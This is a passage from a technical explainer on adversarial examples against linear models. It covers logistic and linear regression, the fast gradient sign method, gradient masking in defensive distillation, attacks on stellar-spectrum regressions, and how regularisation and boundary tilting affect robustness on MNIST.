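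Larger weights also make the model more confident in its mistakes. If the final boundary puts a new example on the wrong side, its score keeps growing in the wrong direction and the loss keeps rising. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network that classified small photographs into ten categories. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, the length of the weight vector in its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

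#### Separable data are common

Training data can be separable even when the classes overlap. If a model has at least as many inputs as training examples, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, a flat boundary can fit any labels, including random ones. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of this situation with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples. The labels were partly random, so the classes overlapped and the correct probabilities were moderate. The training data were still separable, so gradient descent pushed the weights towards infinity.

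The resulting probabilities are wrong even when many of the labels are right. Wu and colleagues proved that training to convergence leaves a gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, but if training stops at a suitable time, the gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Choosing that time requires knowing the true weights, so they present the result as a guarantee for the best possible stopping time, not as a method for choosing it. Stopping early acts much like an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. When Wu and colleagues matched each stopping time with a penalty strength, the early-stopped and penalized weight vectors differed in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

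Linear regression doesn't have this problem because its squared loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as undershooting it, so scaling up the weights eventually makes the fit worse. Logistic regression also normally settles on finite weights when the data aren't separable, because scaling them up raises the loss on misclassified examples.

#### From a curve to a step

As the weights grow, the S-curve plotted against the inputs looks more like a step. The probability is between 5% and 95% when the score is between about −2.9 and 2.9. In input space, this range is a strip around the boundary whose width is about 5.9 divided by the Euclidean length of w. Multiplying the weights by ten makes the strip ten times narrower.

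When people say that logistic regression amplifies perturbations, they probably mean that, with large enough weights, an imperceptible change can take an input from near certainty in one class to near certainty in the other. But the weights cause this change, and the score of a linear regression with the same weights would change at least four times as much as the probability does. It also happens only to inputs very close to the boundary, whose labels were just as easy to flip before the weights grew.

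### Flat tails don't stop an attacker

Conversely, the logistic function's flat tails might seem to protect confident answers. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each input, and this gradient is nearly zero in the tails.

Let y be 1 if the correct class is the positive one and 0 otherwise. The loss is −ln σ(z) in the first case and −ln(1 − σ(z)) in the other, and its derivative with respect to the score is σ(z) − y in both. Since changing input i by one unit changes the score by w_i, the gradient with respect to the input is

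(σ(z) − y)w

The bracket is a single number that multiplies every weight. When y = 1, it is −0.047 at a score of 3, −0.000045 at a score of 10 and about −0.000000002 at a score of 20. The gradient becomes tiny as the score rises, but it always points directly opposite to w, which is the direction the attacker wants to move in.

An attacker who takes steps proportional to the gradient would barely move from a score of 20. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, avoids this by using only the sign of each gradient entry. It moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss, however slowly the loss rises. For logistic regression, those signs depend only on w and the correct class, so the method finds the worst possible ℓ∞ change in a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights can find it without computing the gradient. For a deep network,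 the method only approximates the worst change.

A confident prediction may still be safe if its score is larger than ε‖w‖*. Its distance from the decision boundary then protects it, and would do so equally well if the logistic curve were a straight line.

### When rounding hides the gradient

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If software computes σ(z) directly from its formula, 1 + e^(−z) therefore rounds to 1 once the score z exceeds about 17. The computed probability is then exactly 1, so for a correctly classified positive example σ(z) − y is 0. The gradient and its sign are also 0, and the method leaves the input unchanged.

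In 16-bit arithmetic this happens at a score of about 8, and in 64-bit arithmetic at about 37. For negative examples, the bracket becomes zero only at a more extreme score, because it is σ(z) itself, a small number that isn't subtracted from 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(z) can be represented down to a score of about −88. Below that it underflows, which means it is too small to store and becomes zero.

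The two-input model with its weights multiplied by 100 has a score of 30 at (1, 0.9). As in the original model, any ℓ∞ change above 0.06 in the right direction flips the prediction. But the fast gradient sign method, run in 32-bit arithmetic, would have no effect at any budget, so an evaluator might conclude that the input can't be attacked.

Researchers have made this mistake with deep networks. Defensive distillation, a proposed defence, divides a network's scores by a constant T during training but not when the network is in use. Training compensates by making the scores about T times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tested the defence on MNIST digits with T = 100. The absolute values of the scores summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The defence had cut the success rate of one established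 attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again, made two smaller changes to the attack, and got the distilled network to assign their chosen class to 96.4% of the digits. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of digits against a network with no defence.

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), traces the failure of several older attacks to gradients that 32-bit arithmetic had rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by T fixed the search method that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but not the fast gradient sign method, and they couldn't explain why. In logistic regression, dividing the score by a large enough constant always works, because the gradient's signs are correct once it is no longer zero.

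The problem recurred after defensive distillation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a published defence that classified 81.3% of clean photographs correctly. Attacks that followed the gradient of the usual loss lowered its accuracy only to 78.9%, so it looked almost immune, but nearly every entry of that gradient was zero. A combination of attacks, including some unaffected by the scale of the scores, lowered the accuracy to 40.2%. One of these uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead by another difference between scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the loss.

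Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They rescale the scores so that the gap between the top two classes has a chosen size before they compute the gradient. For logistic regression, an evaluator can skip the gradient and compare each score with ε‖w‖*. Rescaling the model changes both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

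## Can a linear regression that predicts a number be attacked?

An attacker who can change the input by up to ε in some norm can move a linear regression's prediction by up to ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. There is no label to flip, so whether the change does any harm depends on how people use the number.

People sometimes compare the predicted number with a threshold. If a lender rejects every applicant whose predicted loss exceeds t, the regression works as a classifier, and the earlier formula for flipping a label applies with |z − t| in place of |z|, where z is the prediction. In other applications, any error up to some tolerance T is acceptable. If the true value is y, the prediction is already off by |y − z|, so an attacker can push the error past T with a budget larger than (T − |y − z|)/‖w‖*.

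Neither definition helps a scientist who wants to know whether a model has learned something wrong. In *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), the astronomer David Hogg joked that an attack on a classifier seemed to succeed when it embarrassed the people behind the method. Ten days later, in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019), he proposed three criteria. The change to the input must be small in the ℓ2 norm. It must be irrelevant, meaning perpendicular to the direction in which the prediction ought to respond. It must also move the prediction much further than a change of the same size in that direction would. Hogg pointed out that this works only when someone knows, independently of the model, how the prediction ought to respond. Physics provides that knowledge for starlight, but many other fields have no equivalent source.

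The output of a linear regression is unbounded, unlike a probability, which can change by at most 1. Only limits on the inputs, such as the range of a sensor, restrict how far an attacker can shift the prediction.

### The worst squared error

Let e = y − z be the model's error on the original input. The attack adds w·δ to the prediction, so the new error is e − w·δ. The attacker can give w·δ any value from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖*, and does the most damage by pushing the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The old error and the shift then add up:

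worst squared error = (|e| + ε‖w‖*)²

The two-input model with weights (2, −3) predicts 0.3 for the input (1, 0.9). If the true value is 0.5, the error is 0.2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the prediction by up to 0.5. Lowering it to −0.2 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.49. An attacker who doesn't know the true value might raise the prediction to 0.8 instead. This still increases the error to 0.3, because a shift toward the true value increases the error whenever the shift is more than twice the original error.

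Multiplying out the square and averaging over many inputs gives

average of e² + 2ε‖w‖* × (average of |e|) + ε²‖w‖*²

The first term is the ordinary mean squared error. The middle term is the extra error from pushing predictions that were already wrong further from the true values. The last term depends only on the weights and the attack budget, so it applies even to a model with perfect predictions.

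Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derived this formula and pointed out a convenient shortcut. The middle term is never negative and never larger than the other two combined. The average error under attack is therefore between one and two times

ordinary error + ε²‖w‖*²

In the example, this sum is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the true value of 0.49 is 1.7 times as large. Other researchers have derived exact curves for particular kinds of data, but the shortcut needs only the ordinary error and the size of the weights, both of which statisticians have studied for decades. For a nonlinear model, the same argument gives only an upper limit.

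### Two predictors that nearly agree

A regression can have large weights and still make only small errors on ordinary inputs. Suppose two models predict the temperature of a tank from a pair of thermometers mounted side by side, which almost always agree to within a few thousandths of a degree. One model uses the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the other uses (50, −49). At readings of 20.000 and 20.001 degrees, the first predicts 20.00 and the second 19.95, a difference nobody would notice in normal use.

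Now an attacker changes each reading by up to 0.1 degrees. For the first model, the worst change raises both readings and moves the prediction by 0.1 degrees. For the second, the worst change raises one reading and lowers the other, which moves the prediction by 50 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.1 = 9.9 degrees.

This attack meets Hogg's criteria. A warmer tank should raise both readings together, so moving them in opposite directions is irrelevant to the temperature. This irrelevant change has no effect in the first model, but in the second it has 99 times the effect of a relevant change of the same length.

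Such a model can also go wrong without an attacker. If the two thermometers develop independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the second model's predictions are typically off by 7 degrees. With only two inputs, the worst change does 1.4 times as much damage as a random one. The model was protected on ordinary data because the thermometers agreed, and its large weights amplify any disagreement between them.

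Statisticians call this situation collinearity, and it arises easily in least squares. Both models use the average of the two readings in the same way. They differ only in the multiplier on the gap between the readings, which is 0 in the first model and 49.5 in the second. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.002 degrees, and the tank's temperature scatters around the best prediction with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The standard error of the estimated multiplier is then 1/(0.002 × √100) = 50. Even if the right multiplier is zero, about a third of training sets would give one at least as large as 49.5, positive or negative. The copied pixels discussed earlier could leave a model with similar weights, but those weights came from random starting values rather than noise in the data.

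Collinearity makes individual weights hard to interpret. It does little harm to predictions while new data keep the same correlations, but it can do more when they don't. Ribeiro and Schön give formulas for large datasets in which every pair of inputs has the same correlation ρ. With fewer inputs than training examples, the error on ordinary data doesn't depend on ρ, but part of the squared length of the weights grows like 1/(1 − ρ). With half as many inputs as examples, true weights of length 1 and noise with variance 1, the squared length is 2 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 101 when ρ is 0.99. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can then shift the prediction by about 1.0 when ρ is 0.99, compared with 0.14 when the inputs are uncorrelated.

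Huang, Hogg and Villar (2020), in *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, trace several failures of least squares to a large condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the training inputs. These values measure how far the inputs spread in different directions. The paper covers poisoning rather than changes at test time. When there are more input variables than training examples, an attacker can add one well-chosen example that creates a direction with almost no variation and makes later predictions arbitrarily bad. The paper's remedies also apply to the thermometers. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, shrinks the multiplier on the gap. Principal component regression keeps only the directions in which the inputs vary most. For the thermometers, it keeps the average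 of the two readings, so the weights become very nearly (0.5, 0.5).

### More inputs than training examples

When a regression is overparameterised, meaning it has more inputs than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Its error on new data often shows "double descent", rising steeply as the number of inputs approaches the number of examples, then falling again as more inputs are added.

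Ribeiro and Schön studied whether robustness follows the same curve. Their simplest case has independent inputs with variance 1, true weights with a squared length of 2, and noise with variance 1. The values in the table come from their formulas with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Their simulations with 300 training examples closely matched the formulas.

| Inputs per training example | Ordinary squared error | Squared length of the weights | Squared error under attack |
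| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14 to 24 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 58 to 104 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11 to 21 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 to 8.0 |

Past the peak, extra inputs make the model much harder to attack, because the minimum-length solution has more ways to fit the data with small weights. But this robustness is weak. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero has a squared error of 3 in this setting, with or without an attack. With ten inputs per example, the regression has only slightly lower error than that on clean data, and higher error under attack.

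The gain also disappears under an ℓ∞ budget, where the sum of the absolute weights matters instead of the length of the weight vector. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, the length kept falling as they added inputs, but the sum stayed about the same because the weights were spread over more entries. They state this as a conjecture.

#### Small compared with what?

Dividing every input by ten and multiplying every weight by ten leaves all predictions unchanged, but a perturbation of a given size ε can then change the prediction ten times as much. This matters when comparing models with different numbers of inputs, because researchers often rescale the inputs as they add more.

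In one of Ribeiro and Schön's examples, the true value has a standard deviation of 1, and each of n inputs equals that value divided by √n, plus noise of the same typical size. Without an attack, a model that gives every input a weight of 1/√n has a squared error of 1/n, so it becomes nearly perfect as inputs are added. But the absolute values of its weights sum to √n, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move the prediction by 1 with 100 inputs and by 10 with 10,000.

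The nearly perfect model appears to have unlimited vulnerability because the inputs shrink as their number n grows, while the attack budget stays at 0.1. A typical input has size 0.14 when n is 100 and 0.014 when n is 10,000, so a change of 0.1 is then seven times as large as the input it alters. If the budget were a fixed fraction of the typical input, the shift in the prediction would be the same for every n. Ribeiro and Schön found this mismatch, with inputs scaled to a constant ℓ2 length and attacks measured in the ℓ∞ norm, in several influential arguments about high dimensions, including the one by Goodfellow and colleagues.

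Another simulation covered a case where extra inputs do help prediction. Each input was a noisy mixture of 20 hidden variables, and there were 200 training examples. Adding inputs beyond 200 steadily reduced both the ordinary error and the error under ℓ2 attack, to below what smaller models achieved. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1, the error grew in proportion to the number of inputs when the input vector was scaled to a constant length, but stayed roughly flat when it was scaled so that its largest entry had a constant size. Whether extra inputs make the model more or less robust therefore depends largely on what the attacker's budget is meant to represent.

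#### Fitting the noise

Extra input features can make a regression fragile even under an ℓ2 budget. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies datasets on which the minimum-length solution fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost perfectly. It proves that, unless the noise is very small, this solution's squared error under attack grows without limit as training examples are added. The true weights in this setting have bounded length, so the fragility comes from how the model is fitted rather than from the task.

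This seems to contradict Ribeiro and Schön's table, but a rough calculation reconciles them. Fitting the noise in N training examples takes weights with a squared length of about

N × (variance of the noise) / (total variance of the inputs available to fit it)

In the table, every new input adds 1 to the total variance while N stays fixed, so the weights shrink, but in Hao and Zhang's setting, N grows faster than the total variance of the many minor directions that absorb the noise, so the weights grow. Ordinary inputs hardly overlap with the combination of minor directions that the model used, so its predictions stay accurate, but an attacker can deliberately move an input along that combination. This is the same mechanism as in the thermometer example, spread over thousands of inputs. Without noise, the minimum-length weights can't be longer than the true ones, and Hao and Zhang found no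 vulnerability in that case.

Peng and Yang (2026) extended the point beyond linear models in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They proved that any regression method that fits noisy training data exactly has a worse guaranteed error under attack than the best method that doesn't, except when the attack is extremely small. In one simulation, they fitted curves to 80 noisy points with inputs between −2 and 2. A method that smoothed over the noise had a median squared error of 0.072, which rose to 0.158 when an attacker could move each input by 0.05. For a method that passed through every point, the error rose from 0.093 to 0.827. More data can make such a curve worse, because it has to bend sharply to reach more noisy points.

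### An attack on measurements of stars

*Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, by Huang, Martin and colleagues, uses real data to test attacks on regressions. The models estimate a star's properties, such as its temperature and chemical composition, from its spectrum, which is the star's brightness at many wavelengths.

Nobody is likely to tamper with astronomical data deliberately, but one reason to study these attacks is that instruments also introduce errors. When Villar presented the idea at a 2019 workshop, astronomers disagreed about whether such attacks reveal anything important, according to Hogg (2019), in *#MLringberg2019, day 2*. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) treats attacks as a stand-in for natural disturbances such as noise and dead camera pixels. In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics* (2022),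 a simulated instrument error disturbed a neural network's output almost as much as a computed attack of similar size (0.98 against 1.05 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions). However, the researchers had tuned the error to do harm.

Huang and colleagues compared three models. The linear regression calculates each property as a weighted sum of the spectrum's pixels. AstroNN, a Bayesian neural network, also predicts the properties directly from the spectrum. The Cannon instead learns a quadratic function that predicts the spectrum from the properties, as *An Application of Deep Neural Networks in the Analysis of Stellar Spectra* (2017) explains. Given a new spectrum, it searches for the properties whose predicted spectrum matches best. The Cannon is a "generative" model, and the other two are "discriminative".

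The team took 1,000 spectra from the APOGEE sky survey and altered them with the fast gradient sign method, using budgets from 0.001 to 0.02 per pixel. They measured each attack's strength by its "sensitivity quotient", the root-mean-square error it caused divided by the error from random perturbations. At a budget of 0.01, the quotient was 6.92 for the linear regression, 6.93 for AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon. They concluded that generative models resist attacks better.

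#### How far the numbers support the claim

The quotient measures how much worse an attack is than noise, not how much damage the attack does. Multiplying all of a linear model's weights by ten makes every attack ten times as harmful but leaves the quotient unchanged. Both thermometer models would score 1.41 against random changes of the same size per reading, although an attacker can move one model's prediction 99 times as far as the other's. A model that is very fragile to both attacks and noise can still get a good score. The Cannon's lower quotient could therefore mean that attacks affect it less, or that random noise affects it more.

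The attack may also have been weaker on some models. The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear regression that predicts one number, but not for AstroNN or The Cannon, or even for a linear regression whose loss sums the squared errors of several properties. Hogg (2021) later wrote in *adversarial attacks and model derivatives* that getting reliable gradients was one of the project's big problems, because some methods use randomness when they make predictions. He thought the team might have to rebuild all the methods themselves.

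There is a good theoretical reason to expect the claim to hold, at least in simple cases. Suppose that raising one property by one unit adds a fixed pattern a to the spectrum. Fitting that pattern to a new spectrum x by least squares gives the estimate a·x/(a·a), which is a linear regression with weights a/(a·a). Of all the weights that make the prediction rise by one when the property rises by one unit, these have the smallest Euclidean length. For the thermometers, a is (1, 1), since a warmer tank raises both readings equally, and the resulting weights are (0.5, 0.5). A discriminative model has to learn its weights from noisy examples and can end up with (50, −49) instead.

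The argument is weaker when two properties have nearly the same effect on the spectrum, because the fit then depends on small differences between them and collinearity returns. The argument also covers only a linear generative model, while The Cannon is quadratic. Hogg (2020), in *attacks efficiency*, provides some support for the other half of the argument by reporting Huang's finding that different machine-learning methods responded to spectra very differently from one another and from physical models of stars.

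Comparing one generative model with two discriminative ones gives only weak evidence for a claim about whole classes of models, especially since The Cannon, the generative one, differs from the other two in other ways too. Huang and colleagues wrote that their attacks "were not incredibly successful" compared with known attacks on image classifiers, and that they didn't consider the question settled.

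They also ranked AstroNN as less robust than the linear regression, but the quotients differed by only 0.01, so the result is better read as a tie. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) reported a larger gap. It tested regressions that detect faulty or falsified sensor readings in an industrial process, and detectors based on neural networks were often significantly more vulnerable than those based on linear regression.

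## What happened when linear image classifiers were attacked, and why were some easier to fool?

A linear classifier of handwritten digits misclassifies almost every image when an attacker can change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Other linear classifiers fail after changes too small to see. The main difference is how strongly the classifiers were regularised, meaning how heavily large weights were penalised during training.

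### Telling 3s from 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits. They then changed every pixel by 0.25 with the fast gradient sign method, and the error rate rose to 99%. No attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 could do better, because for logistic regression this method finds the worst such change. It shifts each digit's score toward the wrong class by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, and only 1% of the digits had scores far enough on the correct side of zero to stay there.

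The same attack on a softmax regression for all ten digits raised its error rate to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. With more than two classes, the method doesn't always find the most damaging change. The gradient of the loss is the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities, minus the correct class's weight vector. Its signs may not be the best ones for pushing an image into any single wrong class. This hardly matters here, since a better attack could only have fooled the model on the remaining 0.1% of images.

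Goodfellow and colleagues thought the limit of 0.25 per pixel was fair because MNIST pixels are almost binary. The attack can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.25 and lower a white ink pixel from 1 to no less than 0.75. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would therefore undo the attack wherever the original pixel was fully black or fully white. The altered image still contains the information needed to read the digit, but a linear model can't do the rounding because its score changes in proportion to the change in each pixel.

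The change is easy to see. It shifts every pixel by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, covering the digit in a mottled grey pattern. Tanay and Griffin called such changes "very perceptible". The attack still meets the requirement that the correct answer stay the same.

#### What the pattern means

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a person wouldn't recognise the pattern as related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed. They subtracted the average training image of one digit from that of the other, and the result looked much like the weights of the logistic regression. An attack on a 7 therefore fades the strokes that 7s usually have and adds faint strokes where 3s have them.

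Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explained why this is hard to see. The fast gradient sign method changes a pixel whose weight is barely above zero as much as the pixel with the largest weight. Near the edges of the image, where neither digit has much ink, the weights are tiny and their signs look random, so the perturbation has a noisy border.

They also attacked a logistic regression of their own by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, up to a limit of 0.25, so that pixels with negligible weights hardly changed. This attack caused an error rate of 58.9%, against 59.1% for the sign method, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 4.00% instead of 4.57%. Much of the noise in the famous pictures of adversarial examples therefore contributes almost nothing to the attack.

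### A linear classifier for photographs

The classifiers in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* had the much harder task of sorting 64-by-64-pixel photographs into a thousand categories. The best one chose the right category for 3.0% of the photographs and had it among its top five guesses for about 10%. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%.

Karpathy compared models with different amounts of regularisation. With strong regularisation, the weights for each category formed a smooth, blurry picture. Accuracy was 1.6%, and the images that fooled the model looked noticeably different from the originals. With very little regularisation, the weights looked like noise. Accuracy was 2.8%, and the fooling images were almost impossible to tell from the originals.

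An attacker can make the model classify any image as a goldfish by adding a small multiple of the goldfish weights to it. This also works on pure noise.

The classifier misclassified 97% of the photographs before any attack, so the examples show little about how attacks make a model lose correct answers. Karpathy acknowledged that they had less impact than attacks on accurate networks. They do show that an attacker can steer a linear model to a chosen category without visibly changing the photograph, and that similarly accurate models can differ greatly in how much change it takes to fool them. Karpathy judged visibility by eye and tried only a few rounds of settings, so his results demonstrate these effects but don't measure them.

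Karpathy's explanation was that regularisation makes the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move the score by a given amount. That explains why a regularised model is harder to push to 100% confidence, but not why its labels would be harder to flip, since dividing all the weights and constants by ten leaves every label unchanged. Regularisation can make the labels more robust only if it changes the direction of the weights as well as their size.

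### The angle that measures robustness

To measure how easily a linear classifier can be fooled, Tanay and Griffin proposed using the angle θ between its weight vector and the line that joins the mean images of the two classes, such as the average 3 and the average 7. A nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the class with the closer mean, so its boundary is perpendicular to that line and its weight vector points along it, which makes θ zero. Zero is the best value, and when θ is close to 90 degrees, tiny changes to an image are enough to fool the classifier.

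Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give a short derivation of why the angle matters. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w. Count this distance as positive for correctly classified images and negative for misclassified ones, and average it over a training set with equally many images from each class. The constant b cancels, because it adds to the distance in one class and subtracts the same amount in the other. This leaves

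average distance = ½ × (distance between the class means) × cos θ

The distance between the means is a property of the data, so the angle is the only part of this that training can change.

The original paper derives the same angle using mirror images. Reflecting an image in the decision boundary gives the nearest image that the model assigns to the other class with equal confidence. If every reflected 3 were a real 7 and every reflected 7 a real 3, a person would agree with the model about all of them, and there would be no adversarial examples in this sense. Reflection would then map the mean of one class onto the mean of the other, which only happens with the nearest-centroid boundary. Real classes are almost never exact mirror images, so even this boundary usually has adversarial examples, but they are the weakest by this measure.

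The earlier images, whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other, are an exception. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and its weight direction was the same as the nearest-centroid classifier's. Reflecting an image with a black right half across the support vector machine's boundary turns that half white, which produces a genuine member of the other class. Every image is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35, from the boundary.

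### Tilting a boundary at no cost in accuracy

A large angle does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has two inputs, the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the second input is zero in every real example. Models with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give every real example the same score, so they make the same predictions.

| Weights | Angle θ | Average distance to the boundary |
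| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| (1, 10) | 84.3° | 0.0995 |

An attacker can fool the second model by moving the second input by about 0.1, which has no effect on the first model. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Their calculation with a variance of one millionth showed that it works almost as well when the data vary slightly in the extra direction.

They used this to argue against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but for a linear model the two explanations are compatible. In this example, tilting increases the dual norm ‖w‖* without changing the score z, so the smallest budget that flips a label, |z|/‖w‖*, shrinks. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many small changes add up in the score, and tilting explains why ‖w‖* can be so large compared with the scores of real images.

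Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately tilted a logistic regression trained on MNIST 3s and 7s. They looked for the direction in which the training images varied least, and expected it to lie among the pixels near the edge that are black in every digit. They then added k times this direction to the weights, with five values of k between 0 and 100.

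All five models had the same 2.0% error rate, so testing them only on ordinary digits would not tell them apart. But as k increased, a smaller change to an image was enough to switch its classification from a confident 3 to an equally confident 7. If the original weight vector had length 1 and no component in the added direction, k = 100 would bring every real image about a hundred times closer to the boundary.

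### Why ordinary training tilts the boundary

Such a direction has to be added deliberately, so this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training tilts a boundary. To test that, Tanay and Griffin changed the half-image problem by replacing 5% of the images with random ones and keeping the labels. A random image is unrelated to its label, so a classifier can't get more than half of these right on average, and the lowest achievable error rate on new images is 2.5%.

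They trained two support vector machines on this data. One was regularised, so it was allowed to misclassify some training images. It got 2.2% of them wrong, and its angle was 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees. The other had no regularisation and had to classify every training image correctly. It did, but its angle was 0.97 of a right angle, or about 87 degrees. By the cosine formula, its average distance to the boundary was about 21 times smaller than the regularised machine's. The changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they often do with deep networks.

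This was possible because the right half of a normal image is a single shade, so any pattern of weights on that half that sums to zero adds nothing to the image's score. The right half has 5,000 pixels, which allows 4,999 independent patterns of this kind. Each of them does affect the score of a random image. If the training set had 10,000 images, as in the clean version, only about 500 were random, and training could combine these patterns to sort all 500 by their meaningless labels without changing any normal image's score. An attacker can then add the combined pattern faintly to a normal image.

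A large margin, which earlier seemed to be the mark of a classifier that is hard to fool, does little to protect it if mislabelled or meaningless examples determine where the boundary lies. The unregularised boundary has the largest margin on its training data, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training image. Training achieved this by pushing the boundary as far as possible from a few random images that it had to classify correctly, which put it very close to the other 95%.

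Logistic regression without a penalty heads for the same boundary, by the result of Soudry and colleagues, because the spoiled images are separable.

#### What the penalty does

The size of the weights affects the direction of the boundary because it determines which training examples influence the fit. Tanay and Griffin showed this by writing the score as ‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w and d is the example's signed distance to the boundary, positive if the example is on the correct side. The logistic loss on an example is then ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)).

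| Length of w | Loss at distance 1 on the correct side | Loss at distance 1 on the wrong side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

When w is short, the loss is close to ln 2 − ‖w‖d/2, which is linear in d. Every example then influences the boundary equally, and reducing the total loss means increasing the average distance. The boundary with the largest average distance is parallel to the nearest-centroid boundary.

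When the weight vector w is long, correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing to the loss, and each misclassified one contributes roughly ‖w‖ times its distance from the boundary. Training then tilts the boundary to fit the few examples still misclassified. Tilting it in directions where the other examples hardly vary affects them least, because their scores stay almost the same.

So regularisation makes a linear classifier harder to fool because all the training examples influence the fit when the weight vector is short. The same formulas apply, with slightly different constants, to support vector machines, which Tanay and Griffin used in their main experiments instead of logistic regression.

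Too strong a penalty can also leave the boundary poorly placed between the two classes, because the average distance doesn't depend on the constant b. In a later experiment on telling 1s from 8s, Tanay and Griffin found very high error rates at the strongest penalty, although the boundary pointed in the most robust direction.

### From strong to weak regularisation on MNIST

Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the one before. The angle grew steadily from 0.048 of a right angle at the strongest level to 0.92 at the weakest. The error rate on the training digits fell throughout and approached zero at the three weakest levels. The error rate on test digits was lowest at the fourth level and then rose.

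With the strongest regularisation, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As regularisation weakened, they first formed smooth, broad patterns and then began to look like random noise.

To see where the tilt came from, they split the directions perpendicular to the line between the means into 27 groups, ordered by how much the digits vary along them. At the levels with good test accuracy, most of the tilt was in directions where the digits vary a lot. At the three weakest levels, it shifted towards directions where they vary little. The most accurate model used each group roughly in proportion to the spread of the digits in that group.

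None of the models tilted in directions where the digits don't vary at all, because tilting there can't help fit any training example. This differs from the tilting that Tanay, Andrews and Griffin did by hand, and from the case of copied pixels, where random starting weights could cause the tilt.

The most accurate model therefore isn't the most robust one. Some tilt improves predictions, because the nearest-centroid classifier ignores how the digits vary around their means. This tilt also helps an attacker. The tilt at the three weakest levels isn't needed for accuracy, since another classifier is at least as accurate on new digits and harder to fool.

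Tanay and Griffin later repeated the experiment on every pair of digits, with 81 levels of regularisation and 3,000 training images per class. The test error was again lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the digits were to separate. 7s and 9s, which look alike, should produce more tilt than 0s and 1s, because the boundary has to accommodate more examples that are hard to classify.

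### When preparing the data undoes the protection

Regularisation gives this protection only if the penalty applies to weights on the original pixels. Many people first rescale every input pixel to have the same variance, and Tanay and Griffin found that this can remove the protection.

If a pixel is divided by its standard deviation s before training, a weight of v on the rescaled pixel is equivalent to a weight of v/s on the original. The penalty applies to v, so large weights on original pixels that hardly vary add little to the penalty. For the same penalty, the original weight on a pixel near the edge with a standard deviation of 0.001 can be 300 times as large as that on a central pixel with a standard deviation of 0.3.

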